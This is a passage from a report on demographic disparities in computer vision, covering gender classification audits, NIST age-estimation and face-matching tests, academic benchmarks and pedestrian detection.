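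A more serious worry is that nearly all the darker-skinned people in the set are African politicians and nearly all the lighter-skinned ones are Nordic politicians, whose portraits tended to be sharper. Buolamwini and Gebru therefore repeated the analysis on South Africa alone, whose parliament has both darker- and lighter-skinned members and consistent photographs. Error rates for darker-skinned women were 23.8 per cent for Microsoft, 33.1 for IBM and 36.0 for Face++, while all three products classified every lighter-skinned woman correctly. With only about 27 lighter-skinned women in the sample, the true error rate for that group could be as high as 11 per cent, but that is still less than half of Microsoft's rate for darker-skinned women. Differences between the parliaments' photographs are therefore not the main explanation for the gap.

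### How a gender audit became evidence about face matching

Gender Shades did not test face matching, and its conclusion leaves detection, identification and verification to future work.

"Gender Shades" made it easy to confuse gender classification with face matching. Its introduction warns that misidentification from security footage could lead to a wrongful accusation, and notes that police face recognition networks include at least 117 million Americans. Newspapers then dropped the distinction. The New York Times headlined its February 2018 report "Facial Recognition Is Accurate, if You're a White Guy". Critics went on citing the results against matching systems, as Grother and colleagues complained the following year.

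*Does Face Recognition Error Echo Gender Classification Error?* (2021) tested whether photographs that a gender classifier got wrong also caused errors in face matching algorithms. Pairs of different people were less likely to produce a false match if the classifier had mislabelled one of the photographs. But people whose photographs received a mixture of right and wrong labels had more false non-matches. A group with many gender classification errors could therefore have more false non-matches and fewer false matches.

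### The re-test and the companies' responses

Buolamwini and Gebru sent their results to the three companies before publication, and all three released new versions within months. In *Actionable Auditing*, Raji and Buolamwini (2019) ran the same portraits through those versions in August 2018. They also tested Amazon and Kairos, which the first audit had not named.

| Company | Error on darker-skinned women, 2017 (%) | Error on darker-skinned women, 2018 (%) | Error on everyone, 2018 (%) |
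|---|---|---|---|
| Microsoft | 20.8 | 1.5 | 0.5 |
| Face++ | 34.5 | 4.1 | 1.6 |
| IBM | 34.7 | 17.0 | 4.4 |
| Kairos | not tested | 22.5 | 6.6 |
| Amazon | not tested | 31.4 | 8.7 |

Amazon and Kairos classified every lighter-skinned man correctly. Raji and Buolamwini argue that public naming pushed the first three companies to improve, since Amazon and Kairos, which had not been named, did much worse. This is plausible, and the timing fits, but the comparison is weak. Nobody had tested Amazon or Kairos in 2017, so they may have improved just as much from a worse start. The test portraits were also already known, so a company could have added similar faces to its training data and done better on parliamentarians than on other people. IBM's own test of its new version on similar portraits had found an error rate of about 3.5 per cent for darker-skinned women, a fifth of the rate in the re-test.

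Amazon publicly objected to the audit in January 2019. Matt Wood, who ran artificial intelligence at its cloud division, pointed out that gender classification is different from face matching, which police use. He said the researchers had tested an outdated version and ignored the 99 per cent confidence threshold that Amazon recommends to police. He added that Amazon's own test of a newer version had found no significant difference in gender accuracy between ethnic groups. Buolamwini replied that the audit covered a feature Amazon was selling at the time, that nothing forced police to follow the recommended threshold, and that Amazon had not submitted its software to NIST for independent testing. Dozens of researchers, including the Turing Award winner Yoshua Bengio, signed a letter supporting the audit.

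Wood was right that gender classification and face matching are different tasks, but that is an objection to how people used the audit and doesn't refute its findings about gender classification. The threshold he cited was recommended for matching. His point about versions is stronger, because software changes faster than papers are published, and an audit describes a product only as it was on the day of the test. Amazon's internal test could have settled the matter if the company had released the images.

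In June 2020, during the protests after a Minneapolis police officer murdered George Floyd, three of the companies restricted the sale or use of their face recognition software. IBM said it would stop selling general-purpose software for face recognition and analysis. Amazon paused police use of its face recognition for a year, and later extended the pause indefinitely. Microsoft said it would not sell face recognition to American police departments until a federal law regulated it. These decisions mostly concerned matching, which neither audit had tested.

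### Does skin colour itself cause the errors?

In *Understanding Unequal Gender Classification Accuracy from Face Images*, Muthukumar and colleagues (2018) at IBM tested whether skin tone itself causes the accuracy gap reported in Gender Shades. They lightened or darkened the skin in photographs, left the rest of the face alone, and found that the classifier seldom changed its answer. They also cropped out the hair, in case the classifier associated short hair with men, but this did not account for the gap either. A further analysis of which parts of a picture most affected the classifier's answer pointed to the lips, eyes and cheeks, and to make-up as a strong cue for "female". They concluded that the errors probably come from other features that go together with skin type.

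Editing photographs is useful for isolating the effect of skin tone, because the edited picture differs from the original only in what the editor changed, while two real people with different skin tones also differ in many other ways. If a woman's photograph still gets the label "male" after someone lightens her skin, the darkness of her skin did not cause the error.

This does not shrink the gap that Gender Shades measured, however. A classifier that learned what women look like mostly from European women wearing make-up might label many African women as men, whatever shade an editor gave their skin. Buolamwini and Gebru had allowed for this, writing that dark skin might go together with facial geometry or "gender display norms" that were rare in the training data.

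Editing a photograph to darken the skin also does not reproduce the effects of poor exposure. A badly exposed photograph of a dark-skinned person loses detail around the eyes and mouth, but darkening the skin in a well-exposed one leaves most of that detail in place. The experiment therefore tests whether the classifier responds to skin colour, not whether poor exposure of dark skin causes errors in ordinary snapshots. Parliamentary portraits provide little evidence on that question either, because they are well lit.

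*Understanding Fairness of Gender Classification Algorithms Across Gender-Race Groups* (2020) criticizes both studies for relying on closed commercial products, which makes causes hard to find. The researchers trained several neural networks of their own and tested them on large public image sets, including FairFace. Every network was least accurate for Black people, and accuracy was usually lowest for Black women. The pattern evidently extends beyond a few companies' products and beyond images of politicians.

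### Finding faces in damaged pictures

Dooley, Wei and colleagues (2022), in *Robustness Disparities in Face Detection*, audited the detection step. They took photographs from four public collections and damaged them in 15 ways, including blur, digital noise and simulated fog, each at five levels of severity. They tested three commercial detectors, from Amazon, Google and Microsoft, and three academic ones on the damaged images.

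The detectors generally missed more faces when the person had darker skin, was older or looked masculine, or when the original picture was dim. Gender Shades also found more errors on darker skin, but the gender classifiers it tested made most of their mistakes on women. The same company's face detector and gender classifier can therefore have opposite gender gaps in accuracy.

The image collections used in the audit did not record where each face was, so the researchers treated the detector's output on the undamaged picture as the correct answer. A face that the detector missed in both the undamaged and the damaged picture therefore did not count as an error. The figures show how much worse detection gets for each group when picture quality falls, but a detector that already missed many dark-skinned faces in clean photographs could look more accurate than it is.

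### Transgender and non-binary people

Every product in Gender Shades returned one of two gender labels, a view of gender that Buolamwini and Gebru called "reductionist". In *How Computers See Gender*, Scheuerman, Paul and Brubaker (2019) measured how two-label classification affects people who fit the labels badly. They collected 2,450 Instagram photographs, 350 for each of seven hashtags that people had applied to their own pictures, and submitted them to commercial services.

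| Hashtag | Average share classified correctly (%) |
|---|---|
| Woman | 98.3 |
| Man | 97.6 |
| Trans woman | 87.3 |
| Trans man | 70.5 |
| Agender, genderqueer or non-binary | 0 |

Better training data might reduce the errors in the first four rows, but not those in the last, because a program that allows only two answers is wrong about every non-binary person. Adding a third label would help little, since non-binary people don't look any particular way. The exact figures may not hold for trans people in general, because people who tag a picture as trans may be early in their transition or posting about it.

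Some critics conclude that software should not infer gender from faces at all. Os Keyes, in *The Misgendering Machines* (2018), argues that researchers in this field almost always treat gender as binary, fixed and visible in the body, and that a system built on those assumptions excludes trans people however accurate it becomes. On this view, equal error rates would be the wrong goal. A few research uses can still be defended, partly because some concern totals rather than individuals. Someone counting women's screen time across thousands of films can tolerate errors that would be humiliating at the door of a changing room. Researchers also need some kind of gender label to find gaps like the ones in this section. These arguments don't justify a product that addresses or admits people according to a guess, when asking them would be easier and more accurate.

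Some companies came to agree with the critics. In 2020 Google's image-labelling service stopped tagging people as "man" or "woman", and in 2022 Microsoft announced that it would retire the features of its face product that inferred gender and age.

### Age estimation

Age estimation, by contrast, has become more widely used. Laws in several countries now require websites and shops to check customers' ages, and software that estimates age from a selfie is a cheap way to do it. The objection to gender classification applies less here, because a person's age is a fact that can be checked against a birth certificate.

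NIST runs the main public test of age estimation, separately from its tests of face matching. *Face Analysis Technology Evaluation* (Hanaoka, Ngan and colleagues, 2024), which NIST has updated many times since, used about eleven million photographs from American visa applications, immigration offices, border crossings and arrests. Its basic measure is the mean absolute error, the average number of years by which estimates are too high or too low. On the same visa photographs, the best algorithm's error fell from 4.3 years in 2014 to 3.1 in 2024.

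The next table shows the lowest error any algorithm achieved for each group on the immigration office photographs, which are of good quality. It compares the six algorithms NIST tested first, in 2024, with all 33 it had tested by August 2025.

| Region of birth | Women, first six | Women, August 2025 | Men, first six | Men, August 2025 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| East Africa | 4.2 | 3.2 | 3.3 | 2.5 |
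| West Africa | 3.8 | 3.3 | 3.0 | 2.6 |
| South Asia | 3.0 | 2.6 | 2.4 | 2.0 |
| South-East Asia | 2.9 | 2.4 | 2.2 | 1.9 |
| East Asia | 2.8 | 2.2 | 2.2 | 1.9 |
| Eastern Europe | 3.0 | 2.1 | 2.0 | 1.6 |

In every region, the lowest error for women is higher than the lowest for men, a pattern that Hanaoka (2025) also reported in *FATE*. Error fell for every group. The difference in error between East African women and East European men shrank by about a quarter, from 2.2 years to 1.6, but the error for East African women was still twice as large, compared with 2.1 times before. How much the disparity appears to have narrowed therefore depends on whether it is reported as a difference or a ratio.

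Some of the measured error in age estimates for people from African countries may come from inaccurate birth dates. Many people born in Somalia or Sudan have no registered date of birth, and immigration files often list 1 January instead. This would inflate the measured error for everyone from those countries, but it would not explain why the error is higher for women than for men.

Errors for Africans fell further in 2026. According to Biometric Update's *ROC impresses in NIST biometric age estimation benchmark, Shufti makes debut*, a new algorithm from the American company ROC had the lowest errors yet for West Africans in NIST's February update, 2.9 years for women and 2.5 for men. ROC's two earlier versions had errors of 4.6 and 4.2 years for West African women. If the best result for East European men was still 1.6 years, the gap between them and West African women had fallen to 1.3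 years, from 1.8 among the first six algorithms, but the ratio of their errors had fallen only from 1.9 to 1.8. In May, Biometric Update's *NIST biometric age estimation update show demographic, accuracy gains* reported that disparities were falling among the newest algorithms. Innovatrics, a Slovak company, had reduced its error for East African women to below 3.5 years, from 3.9 the previous August.

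Progress varies a lot between companies. Neurotechnology's second version cut the error for West African men from 6.9 years to 3.8 and left East European men at 3.0, which narrowed the gap between the two groups. Incode's second version slightly improved the result for East European men but not for East African women. Singal (2026), in *NIST age estimation results show why the best algorithm depends on the use case*, notes that the rankings change with the demographic group, the image resolution and the ages that matter to the buyer.

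A service for teenagers has little room for error in estimating age. Yoti, a British company, had the lowest error for ages 13 to 16 in NIST's July 2025 results. Its chief executive put that error at 2.06 years in Biometric Update's *Latest NIST age estimation test shows gains by Cognitec, Idemia, Innovatrics, Yoti*. An error of that size can easily place a 12-year-old in the permitted range. ROC's new algorithm performed very well on West Africans, but it ranked 15th at keeping children aged 8 to 12 out of the 13-to-16 band and 25th at keeping out people aged 17 to 22.

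The average error also doesn't show whether software guesses too high or too low, and Hanaoka and colleagues warn against using it to judge age checks. Shops and websites often set a "challenge age" of 25 and require other proof of age from anyone who looks younger. The most important error is then the share of under-18s whom the software judges to be 25 or over. For the best algorithm in May 2026, this was 1.7 per cent on one set of photographs. The software can also make the opposite error and judge adults too young. An algorithm from Entrust did this to 6.0 per cent of women and 12.8 per cent of men, although the average error is usually larger for women. This could happen if the software tends to overestimate women's ages, in which case it would wrongly challenge fewer adult women but let more underage girls through.

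Picture quality affects the error in age estimates as much as a new version of the algorithm does. NIST's border photographs come from officers' webcams, and NIST (2026) describes many of them as badly lit or taken at an angle. Incode's first algorithm had an error of 4.2 years for East African women on immigration-office photographs and 7.3 years on the border photographs. For East European men, the error rose from 2.1 to 4.1 years. A teenager's selfie in a dark bedroom is probably closer in quality to the border photographs.

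The British government plans to use age estimation in asylum cases, where officials must often decide whether someone without papers is a child, and a mistake is far more serious than a refused purchase. In May 2026 the Home Office awarded the German company Cognitec a contract to supply the technology. Biometric Update's *From phrenology to performance data, UK immigration age estimation debate intensifies* reports that Home Office figures show an average error of 4.6 years for girls from sub-Saharan Africa. In NIST's tests, Cognitec's algorithms classified more than half of West African 16-year-olds as over 18 in all four sets of photographs.

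Cognitec replied that every algorithm in NIST's test shows demographic differences, and that its own are small compared with those of similarly accurate software. The August 2025 figures partly support this. Cognitec's error for East African women was 1.8 times its error for East European men. The ratio was higher for Regula and Innovatrics but lower for one of Idemia's algorithms. A low ratio doesn't protect a West African 16-year-old, however, if the software classifies most people like him as adults. Officials also make mistakes without software, and in 2025 they wrongly treated 755 children as adults. The Home Office needs to know whether its officials make fewer such mistakes when they have the software's estimate, which NIST doesn't measure because it tests the software alone.

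## What large tests of face matching have found

Researchers had found unequal error rates in face matching well before deep learning became the standard method in the mid-2010s. In *An Other-Race Effect for Face Recognition Algorithms*, Jonathon Phillips, Alice O'Toole and colleagues (2011) combined eight algorithms from Western countries into one program and five from East Asian countries into another, all drawn from an international competition. At the low false match rates that security systems need, the Western program was more accurate on Caucasian faces and the East Asian program on East Asian faces. Most people similarly recognize faces of their own race best.

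In *Face Recognition Performance*, Brendan Klare and colleagues (2012) tested six algorithms on police mugshots. The three commercial algorithms were less accurate on women than on men, on Black people than on white or Hispanic people, and on people aged 18 to 30 than on older adults. Klare and colleagues compared the groups at equal false match rates, which in effect gives each group its own threshold. With one threshold for everyone, the lower accuracy on Black people could therefore appear as extra false matches rather than extra false rejections, a pattern NIST later found in American mugshots.

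### How NIST ran its 2019 study

In December 2019 NIST published by far the largest test of how face-matching error rates differ across demographic groups. Grother and colleagues ran 189 algorithms from 99 developers on 18.27 million photographs of 8.49 million people, drawn from four collections held by American government agencies.

| Collection | Photograph quality | Group labels | Main use in the study |
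|---|---|---|---|
| Mugshots | Good | Race, sex, age | Both kinds of error among Americans, and all searches |
| Applications for immigration benefits | Good | Country of birth, sex, age | False matches by country |
| Visa applications | Good | Country of birth, sex, age | False matches by age |
| Border crossings | Often poor | Country of birth, sex, age | False non-matches by country |

To measure false matches by country, they compared about 442,000 application photographs with a similar number of photographs of other people. Everyone pictured was born in one of 24 countries. Each of the 126 one-to-one algorithms made 195 billion comparisons. They set each algorithm's threshold beforehand on a separate set of mugshots, aiming for a false match rate of 0.00003, and used the same threshold for everyone.

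They then sorted the comparisons by how alike the two people were. Within every country, false matches were more than ten times as frequent between people of the same sex, age group and country as between people paired at random. Earlier tests had usually paired people at random. Grother and colleagues argue that this understates the risk, because someone using a stolen passport would choose one from a person of similar age, sex and ethnicity. Random pairing can also hide differences in error rates between groups, because the two people in most pairs look too different to match.

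The study has several limits. Developers submitted prototypes, which were not necessarily the products they sold. NIST used no surveillance video or web images and did not investigate causes. Grother and colleagues also declined to average results across algorithms because a customer normally uses only one. They compared such averaging to averaging the temperatures of Montreal and Miami.

### False matches

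False match rates often differed between groups by a factor of 10 to more than 100. They were usually highest for people born in West Africa, East Africa and East Asia, somewhat lower for those born in South Asia and Central America, and lowest for those born in Eastern Europe. The table gives results for two of the more accurate algorithms, one from Imperial College London and one from the Chinese company Yitu. Each figure is the number of false matches per 100,000 comparisons between people aged 35 to 50 of the same sex and country.

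| Country of birth | Imperial, men | Imperial, women | Yitu, men |
|---|---|---|---|
| Poland | 3.4 | 7.6 | 3.2 |
| India | 26 | 76 | 4.5 |
| Nigeria | 47 | 120 | 11 |
| China | 100 | 280 | 3.0 |
| Vietnam | 150 | 540 | 11 |
| Ethiopia | 130 | 420 | 63 |
| Somalia | 680 | 4,900 | 250 |
| Somalia divided by Poland | 200 | 650 | 80 |

Polish men had almost exactly NIST's target error rate, 3 in 100,000. Somali women had a rate of about 1 in 20 with Imperial's algorithm, so a lock using that threshold would give them very little protection from one another. Grother and colleagues compare a hundredfold increase in the false match rate to replacing a four-digit PIN with a two-digit one.

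The Somali figures are so extreme that Grother and colleagues suspected some people had been registered twice. But the same person should rarely be registered under two nationalities, and Somali faces also matched Ethiopian faces unusually often. The sample was also adequate, with 1.7 million comparisons among 1,974 Somali men. Many Somali women wore headdresses that left only the face visible, which may have increased false matches, but the men almost never covered their heads. The high rate among Somali men therefore has no simple explanation, and it occurred with almost every algorithm.

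Women usually had two to five times as many false matches as men of the same age and country. False match rates were also higher for children and elderly people, and older women from the same country often had the highest rates. Many summaries compare countries using only middle-aged men, which leaves out the people with the largest differentials.

In the American mugshots, American Indians had the highest false match rates. NIST set each algorithm's threshold to give white men a false match rate of 1 in 10,000. At that threshold, Imperial's algorithm had a rate 68 times as high for American Indian women as for white men, and 47 times as high for American Indian men. Black and Asian women typically had about ten times the rate of white men. Public debate in the United States has concentrated on Black faces, and few academic datasets have a category for American Indians.

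Smaller studies had already found differences in the same direction. Grother and colleagues cite work from the Florida Institute of Technology that found false matches about ten times as frequent among African Americans as among Caucasians, and work from the University of Texas at Dallas that found a similar result for Asian students. Those researchers used other photographs and mostly other algorithms, so the pattern cannot be due entirely to a peculiarity of NIST's files.

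### False non-matches

False non-match rates differed much less between groups, usually by a factor below 3, and the ranking of the groups depended on the photographs. The next table shows the percentage of same-person mugshot pairs that Imperial's algorithm wrongly rejected at one strict threshold.

| Race label | Women | Men |
|---|---|---|
| American Indian | 1.70 | 1.21 |
| Asian | 1.43 | 0.51 |
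| White | 0.77 | 0.62 |
| Black | 0.36 | 0.21 |

Black men were falsely rejected a third as often as white men, but had a higher false match rate. A general upward shift in scores would produce both differences. American Indians had more errors of both kinds than white people, which a uniform shift cannot explain. The algorithm was worse at telling American Indians apart, and no change of threshold could make both of their error rates as low as those of white people.

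The mugshot results are less certain for some groups because they rest on far fewer pairs of photographs. NIST's *Ongoing Face Recognition Vendor Test (FRVT) Part 3* (2019), an annex to the main study, lists almost two million same-person pairs for Black men but only 10,995 for Asian women. An error rate of 1.43 per cent among Asian women therefore represents about 157 rejections, which is enough to show a gap but not to measure it precisely. Grother and colleagues also warn that the racial differences may partly reflect the time between photographs, since ageing strongly affects false non-matches and they had not yet adjusted for it.

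The advantage for Black faces in police mugshots did not extend to pictures taken at border crossings, where the same algorithms could put Black people at a disadvantage. When NIST compared good application photographs with border pictures, people born in Africa and the Caribbean usually had the highest rates of false non-matches. Many of the border pictures underexposed dark skin because of bright light behind the traveller. Mugshots rarely have this problem, because the photographic standard for them explicitly provides for both dark and light skin.

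The choice of algorithm mattered more than the traveller's country of birth. False non-match rates on the border pictures ranged from about 0.1 per cent to more than 10 per cent across algorithms. For the more accurate algorithms, the rates generally varied between countries by a factor of only two or three. An algorithm from VisionLabs, one of the best, wrongly rejected fewer than 1 per cent of people in almost every group, and its highest rates, for Liberian and Somali women under 45, were below 1.4 per cent. A traveller who is wrongly rejected can usually try again, although a second attempt in the same bad light may fail for the same reason.

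Women had more false non-matches than men with most algorithms, but men had more among people born in Kenya, Nigeria and Jamaica. Grother and colleagues therefore reject any universal statement about sex and false non-matches. They found much more consistently that women have more false matches than men.

### Algorithms developed in China

Some algorithms from China did not have the usual high false match rate for East Asian faces. In the table above, Yitu's rate for Chinese men was 3.0 in 100,000, slightly below its rate for Polish men, whereas Imperial's rate for Chinese men was about 30 times its rate for Polish men. Grother and colleagues found low rates for East Asian faces in algorithms from several other Chinese developers, including Megvii (the company behind Face++), Hikvision and Dahua.

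This is one of the study's most important results because it shows that East Asian faces are not too alike for software to tell apart. If one algorithm can tell Chinese men apart as accurately as Polish men in the same photographs, high error rates in other algorithms are not inevitable. Phillips, O'Toole and colleagues had found the same thing with the very different algorithms of the previous decade.

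Some Chinese algorithms still had high false match rates across East Asia, including those from SenseTime, DeepGlint and AlphaFace, which were among the more accurate Chinese ones. Even Yitu's algorithm had a false match rate about four times as high for Vietnamese men as for Chinese men, and its rate for Somali men was far higher. NIST's press release first limited the exception to "some algorithms" from Asian countries, but then described it as if it covered algorithms developed in Asia generally.

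This may be because Chinese companies trained on more Chinese faces. Yitu told a meeting in 2017 that its training data included about a billion photographs of Chinese nationals. But its algorithm also had fairly low false match rates for West Africans, and the few algorithms from Indian and Bangladeshi developers had no comparable advantage on South Asian faces. NIST did not know what was in the developers' training data, and a developer's nationality is a poor guide to it.

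### Searches with no detectable gap

For one-to-many searches, NIST used only mugshots of Black and white Americans, mostly aged 20 to 40. One database contained 800,000 white men and 800,000 white women, another 500,000 Black men and 500,000 Black women, and a third 800,000 men of each race. Most algorithms with a false positive gap in one-to-one tests also had one in these searches, and NIST reported higher false positive rates for Black women. When the person searched for was in the database, algorithms usually missed Black men slightly less often than white men.

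NIST detected no false positive differential in algorithms from six developers (Idemia, NEC, Aware, Toshiba, Tevian and RealNetworks). Their false positive rates also stayed roughly constant as the database grew, which suggests that they adjusted scores using the rest of the database. A one-to-one algorithm cannot do this. NEC's algorithm was also, on many measures, the most accurate that NIST had evaluated, so an algorithm could be accurate without a detectable false positive differential.

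Equalizing false positives may have increased false negatives for Black men. Idemia, Aware and Tevian also appear in Grother and colleagues' list of developers whose algorithms missed Black men at least as often as white men. This could be because their software lowered scores that were too high for Black faces, which would remove some correct matches along with the false positives. That explanation is plausible but uncertain, because the two lists may refer to different versions of the companies' software. Even if it is right, avoiding many false accusations could be worth losing a small advantage in false negatives.

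### What NIST's running table measures

In 2019 Grother and colleagues wrote that NIST's tests gave developers a strong incentive to reduce false negatives overall, and promised to publish results that would also encourage them to equalise false positive rates across groups. NIST now publishes a running table of one-to-one algorithms, whose demographic figures were last updated in March 2025. It compares good portraits of people of the same sex, age group and region of birth, at a threshold that gives each algorithm an overall false match rate (FMR) of 0.00003.

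| Column | What it contains | How to read it |
|---|---|---|
| Summary FNMR | Overall share of genuine pairs rejected | Lower means more accurate |
| Best and worst FMR | Lowest and highest rates among 50 groups | The worst rate matters more than the best |
| Four measures of inequality | Three ratios and the Gini coefficient | Lower means more equal |
| Average distance from the geometric mean | Typical gap on a logarithmic scale | 0 is equal, and 0.5 means a typical factor of about 3 |
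| Region compared with Eastern Europe | Rates for East Africa, East Asia and South Asia | 1 means the same average rate |
| Women compared with men | Average over 25 combinations of region and age | 1 means the same average rate |
| Over-65s compared with ages 20 to 35 | Average over 10 combinations of region and sex | 1 means the same average rate |

The comparisons in the last three rows use averages, so a ratio of 1 can hide differences that cancel out. An algorithm might produce twice as many false matches for young East African men as for young East European men, and half as many for old East African men as for old East European men, and the two regions would still appear equal. The worst FMR does not have this problem. A buyer should look at the worst rate and the summary FNMR together, then use the regional and sex columns to see whom the errors are likely to affect.

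A separate table reports false negatives by region of birth. It compares airport entry photographs with good portraits at a stricter threshold, which gives an overall FMR of 0.00001. The results therefore combine the effects of the algorithm and the airport's cameras, as they did in the earlier border test. The table does not break the results down by sex or age, so it cannot show whether older African women are falsely rejected more often than younger ones.

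In this table, more accurate algorithms do not necessarily have more equal false match rates (FMRs) across groups. NIST sets each algorithm's threshold to give the same overall FMR, so an algorithm that separates faces better has a lower false non-match rate, but its false matches may be just as concentrated in certain groups. Suppose two algorithms both have an FMR of 300 in 100,000 for West African women and 3 in 100,000 for Polish men. If one rejects 2 per cent of genuine pairs and the other rejects 0.2 per cent, the second is much more accurate but has the same hundredfold gap in false matches.

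As algorithms have become more accurate, the absolute gaps between groups in false negative rates have shrunk, because an algorithm that wrongly rejects very few people cannot have a large gap in rejections. Accuracy is less closely linked to equality in false positives. In 2019, the search algorithms with the most equal false positive rates were among the most accurate, but several accurate one-to-one algorithms had large gaps.

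### Recent results for searches

NIST's newer search test includes people from Eastern Europe, West Africa, East Asia and South Asia, while the 2019 searches covered only Black and white Americans. It compares good-quality application photographs with a database of border photographs of about 350,000 people. In slides updated in December 2025, NIST gives an example in which the false positive identification rate (FPIR) for East Asian women was about 200 times that for East European women. In another example, the FPIR for West African women was 19 times that for East European women. With a further algorithm, no group's FPIR was more than three times that for East European women.

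Part of these gaps comes from unequal group sizes in the database, which contains about 94,000 East Asian women, 28,000 East European women and 10,700 West African women. If nearly all false matches occur within a group, dividing the FPIR ratio by the ratio of group sizes gives a rough estimate of how much the underlying FMRs differ.

| Women compared with East Europeans | FPIR ratio | Relative number in database | Estimated FMR ratio |
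|---|---|---|---|
| East Asia | 200 | 3.4 | 60 |
| West Africa | 19 | 0.38 | 50 |

The estimated differences are similar, although the FPIR ratios differ by a factor of ten. In a database with equal numbers from each region, the West African women's FPIR would therefore have been far closer to the East Asian women's. The calculation does not apply to algorithms that adjust scores using the rest of the database.

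With this database, an ordinary search algorithm with identical false match rates for every group would still give East Asian women about 3.4 times the FPIR of East European women. The most equal example's ratio of no more than 3 is therefore very good for East Asian women. Some recent software evidently has small false positive gaps, while other software in the same test has very large ones.

### Why academic benchmarks give different gaps

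Most academic researchers test on public collections instead of government photographs. The best known is Racial Faces in the Wild, which Mei Wang, Weihong Deng and colleagues introduced in 2019. It contains photographs of celebrities from MS-Celeb-1M, a large web collection, divided into Caucasian, Asian, Indian and African groups of about 3,000 people each. Each group has 3,000 pairs of photographs that show the same person and 3,000 pairs that show different people.

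Wang and colleagues found that commercial systems and published academic algorithms all made more errors on African faces than on Caucasian faces. Microsoft's system was wrong on about 24 per cent of African pairs and 12 per cent of Caucasian pairs. The system from Baidu, a Chinese company, was slightly more accurate on Asian faces than on Caucasian faces. These results agree with NIST's on which groups have more errors, but the sizes of the gaps are not comparable.

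One reason is that accuracy on this benchmark combines false matches and false non-matches in equal proportions, usually with a separate threshold for each group, which can hide a gap. Even with a shared threshold, a benchmark full of difficult pairs measures far more common errors than NIST does. In the bell-curve example from the start of this report, a shift of half a standard deviation multiplies false matches by 7 at an FMR of 0.00003, but only by 2.5 at an FMR of 5 per cent.

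The benchmark is also too small to measure error rates at the thresholds that most security systems use. At an FMR of 0.00003, 3,000 random pairs would produce 0.09 false matches on average, so there would usually be none. The benchmark's lookalike pairs produce more errors, but if the lookalikes selected for one group were closer than those selected for another, that alone would create a gap in error rates.

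The labels and photographs also cause problems. Wang and colleagues used nationality to find Asian and Indian celebrities but face classification software to find African and Caucasian ones, so the software's mistakes could affect who was included in each group. The pictures vary in pose, lighting and age, unlike passport-style portraits. MS-Celeb-1M may also include people who appear in the test, which can make an algorithm trained on it look more accurate than it would be on people outside its training data.

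Joseph Robinson and colleagues introduced Balanced Faces in the Wild in 2020 and did not deliberately select lookalikes for it. It has eight groups, one for each sex under the labels Asian, Black, Indian and White, with 100 people per group and 25 photographs per person. They found that the best threshold differed between groups, so one shared threshold produced unequal error rates. This agrees with NIST's main result.

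With only 100 people in each group, however, a few unusually similar faces could change a group's FMR considerably. The balanced group sizes make comparisons more convenient, but the results are less precise than NIST's.

Both collections are useful for research on training methods, because anyone can repeat the test and examine the pictures. Their pictures also resemble informal photographs more closely than NIST's portraits do. But a training method that halves the gap between groups on either collection may not halve it at a passport gate.

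### Do the best products have negligible gaps?

The Security Industry Association's *What NIST Data Shows About Facial Recognition and Demographics* argues from NIST's results that differences between groups are "undetectable" in the most accurate technologies, and concludes that bias is not inherent in face recognition. It adds that American government agencies already use some of the best suppliers, and that poor algorithms are less likely to reach the market.

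The evidence for the first claim is solid but narrow. NIST's "undetectable" result concerned false positives in search algorithms from six developers, tested on Black and white Americans. It did not cover one-to-one algorithms or establish equal false positive rates for people from East Asia or East Africa. The recent search example with ratios of no more than 3 gives broader support, but the same slides include a ratio of 200, so a buyer cannot assume that a given current product will do as well.

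The association also uses results about false non-matches to play down differences in false matches. It quotes NIST as finding that error rates in verification were "absolutely low" and demographic differentials "much smaller" than those of gender classifiers. Both remarks come from a discussion of false non-matches in Grother and colleagues' report, which also describes false match rates that differ by factors of 10 to more than 100.

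A better argument is that both error rates may be tiny even when the ratio between them is large. The Security Industry Association gives the example of an algorithm with a false match rate of 0.01 per cent for white men, 0.025 per cent for Black men and 0.1 per cent for Black women. If a stranger tries once to unlock someone's phone, even the highest rate gives only a 1 in 1,000 chance of a match. But the risk grows when the system compares a face with many others. The association mentions a flight with 250 passengers as a small database that limits false positives. If all 250 belonged to the same group as an outsider at the gate, the outsider would match someone about 2.5 per cent of the time if the group were white men and 22 per cent if it were Black women. An airline would probably choose a stricter threshold, which would reduce both figures but could increase the ratio between them.

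The association also points out that nearly all country-to-country comparisons outside Somalia had false match rates below 1 per cent. This is a weak standard for security, since 1 per cent is more than 300 times the rate NIST aimed for. The comparisons also include pairings such as Poland with Ghana, in which false matches are extremely rare. The 24 countries of birth make 576 possible pairings, and only 24 of these pair people from the same country.

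The association's doubts about the Somali results are more reasonable. One accurate algorithm had an FMR of about 1 per cent for Somalis but only 0.07 per cent for neighbouring Ethiopians, and the association suspects labelling mistakes or differences in how officials took the photographs. NIST had considered and rejected mislabelling, but had not fully explained the difference. Removing Somalia from the study would reduce the largest ratios but leave a substantial gap, since the Ethiopian rate was still more than 20 times the target of 0.003 per cent.

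A company that claims to have eliminated demographic differentials should therefore be able to state the exact algorithm version, the threshold, the groups tested and both error rates for each group. A good result for its search software is not enough if the customer plans to use its one-to-one software. Grother and colleagues advise owners to test the algorithm on their own photographs, since even a threshold set on one collection may not work on another. When NIST applied thresholds set on mugshots to immigration portraits, algorithms from SenseTime and Panasonic had high false match rates for almost everyone, although the photographs in both sets were well lit.

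## What has been found in other vision systems

Most research on unequal errors concerns faces, but similar gaps can occur in any software that interprets pictures of people, their bodies or their homes. There is less evidence about these other systems, and some of the best-known figures turned out to be smaller when researchers re-examined them.

### Pedestrian detection and skin tone

A pedestrian detector draws a box around each person it finds in a street scene. Wilson, Hoffman and Morgenstern (2019), in *Predictive Inequity in Object Detection*, compared how well detectors found people with lighter skin (Fitzpatrick types 1 to 3) and darker skin (types 4 to 6). They used BDD100K, a collection of car-camera pictures from New York and the San Francisco area. Most pedestrians appeared too small for anyone to grade their skin tone, so the researchers kept only people whose boxes covered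 at least 10,000 pixels. That left 487 people in the main test, 100 of them with darker skin.

The score is average precision, which runs from 0 to 100 and is high when a detector finds most people and raises few false alarms. A predicted box counts as correct if it overlaps enough with the true one, measured as the area the two boxes share divided by the total area they cover. The table gives averages for eight detectors.

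| People in the test | Overlap required (%) | Lighter skin | Darker skin |
|---|---|---|---|
| Main test, 487 people | 50 | 92.0 | 91.4 |
| Main test, 487 people | 75 | 67.1 | 55.9 |
| Larger set, 3,513 people | 50 | 90.7 | 93.2 |
| Larger set, 3,513 people | 75 | 62.0 | 62.2 |
| Larger set without partly hidden people, 2,425 people | 50 | 94.6 | 95.1 |
| Larger set without partly hidden people, 2,425 people | 75 | 68.6 | 65.1 |

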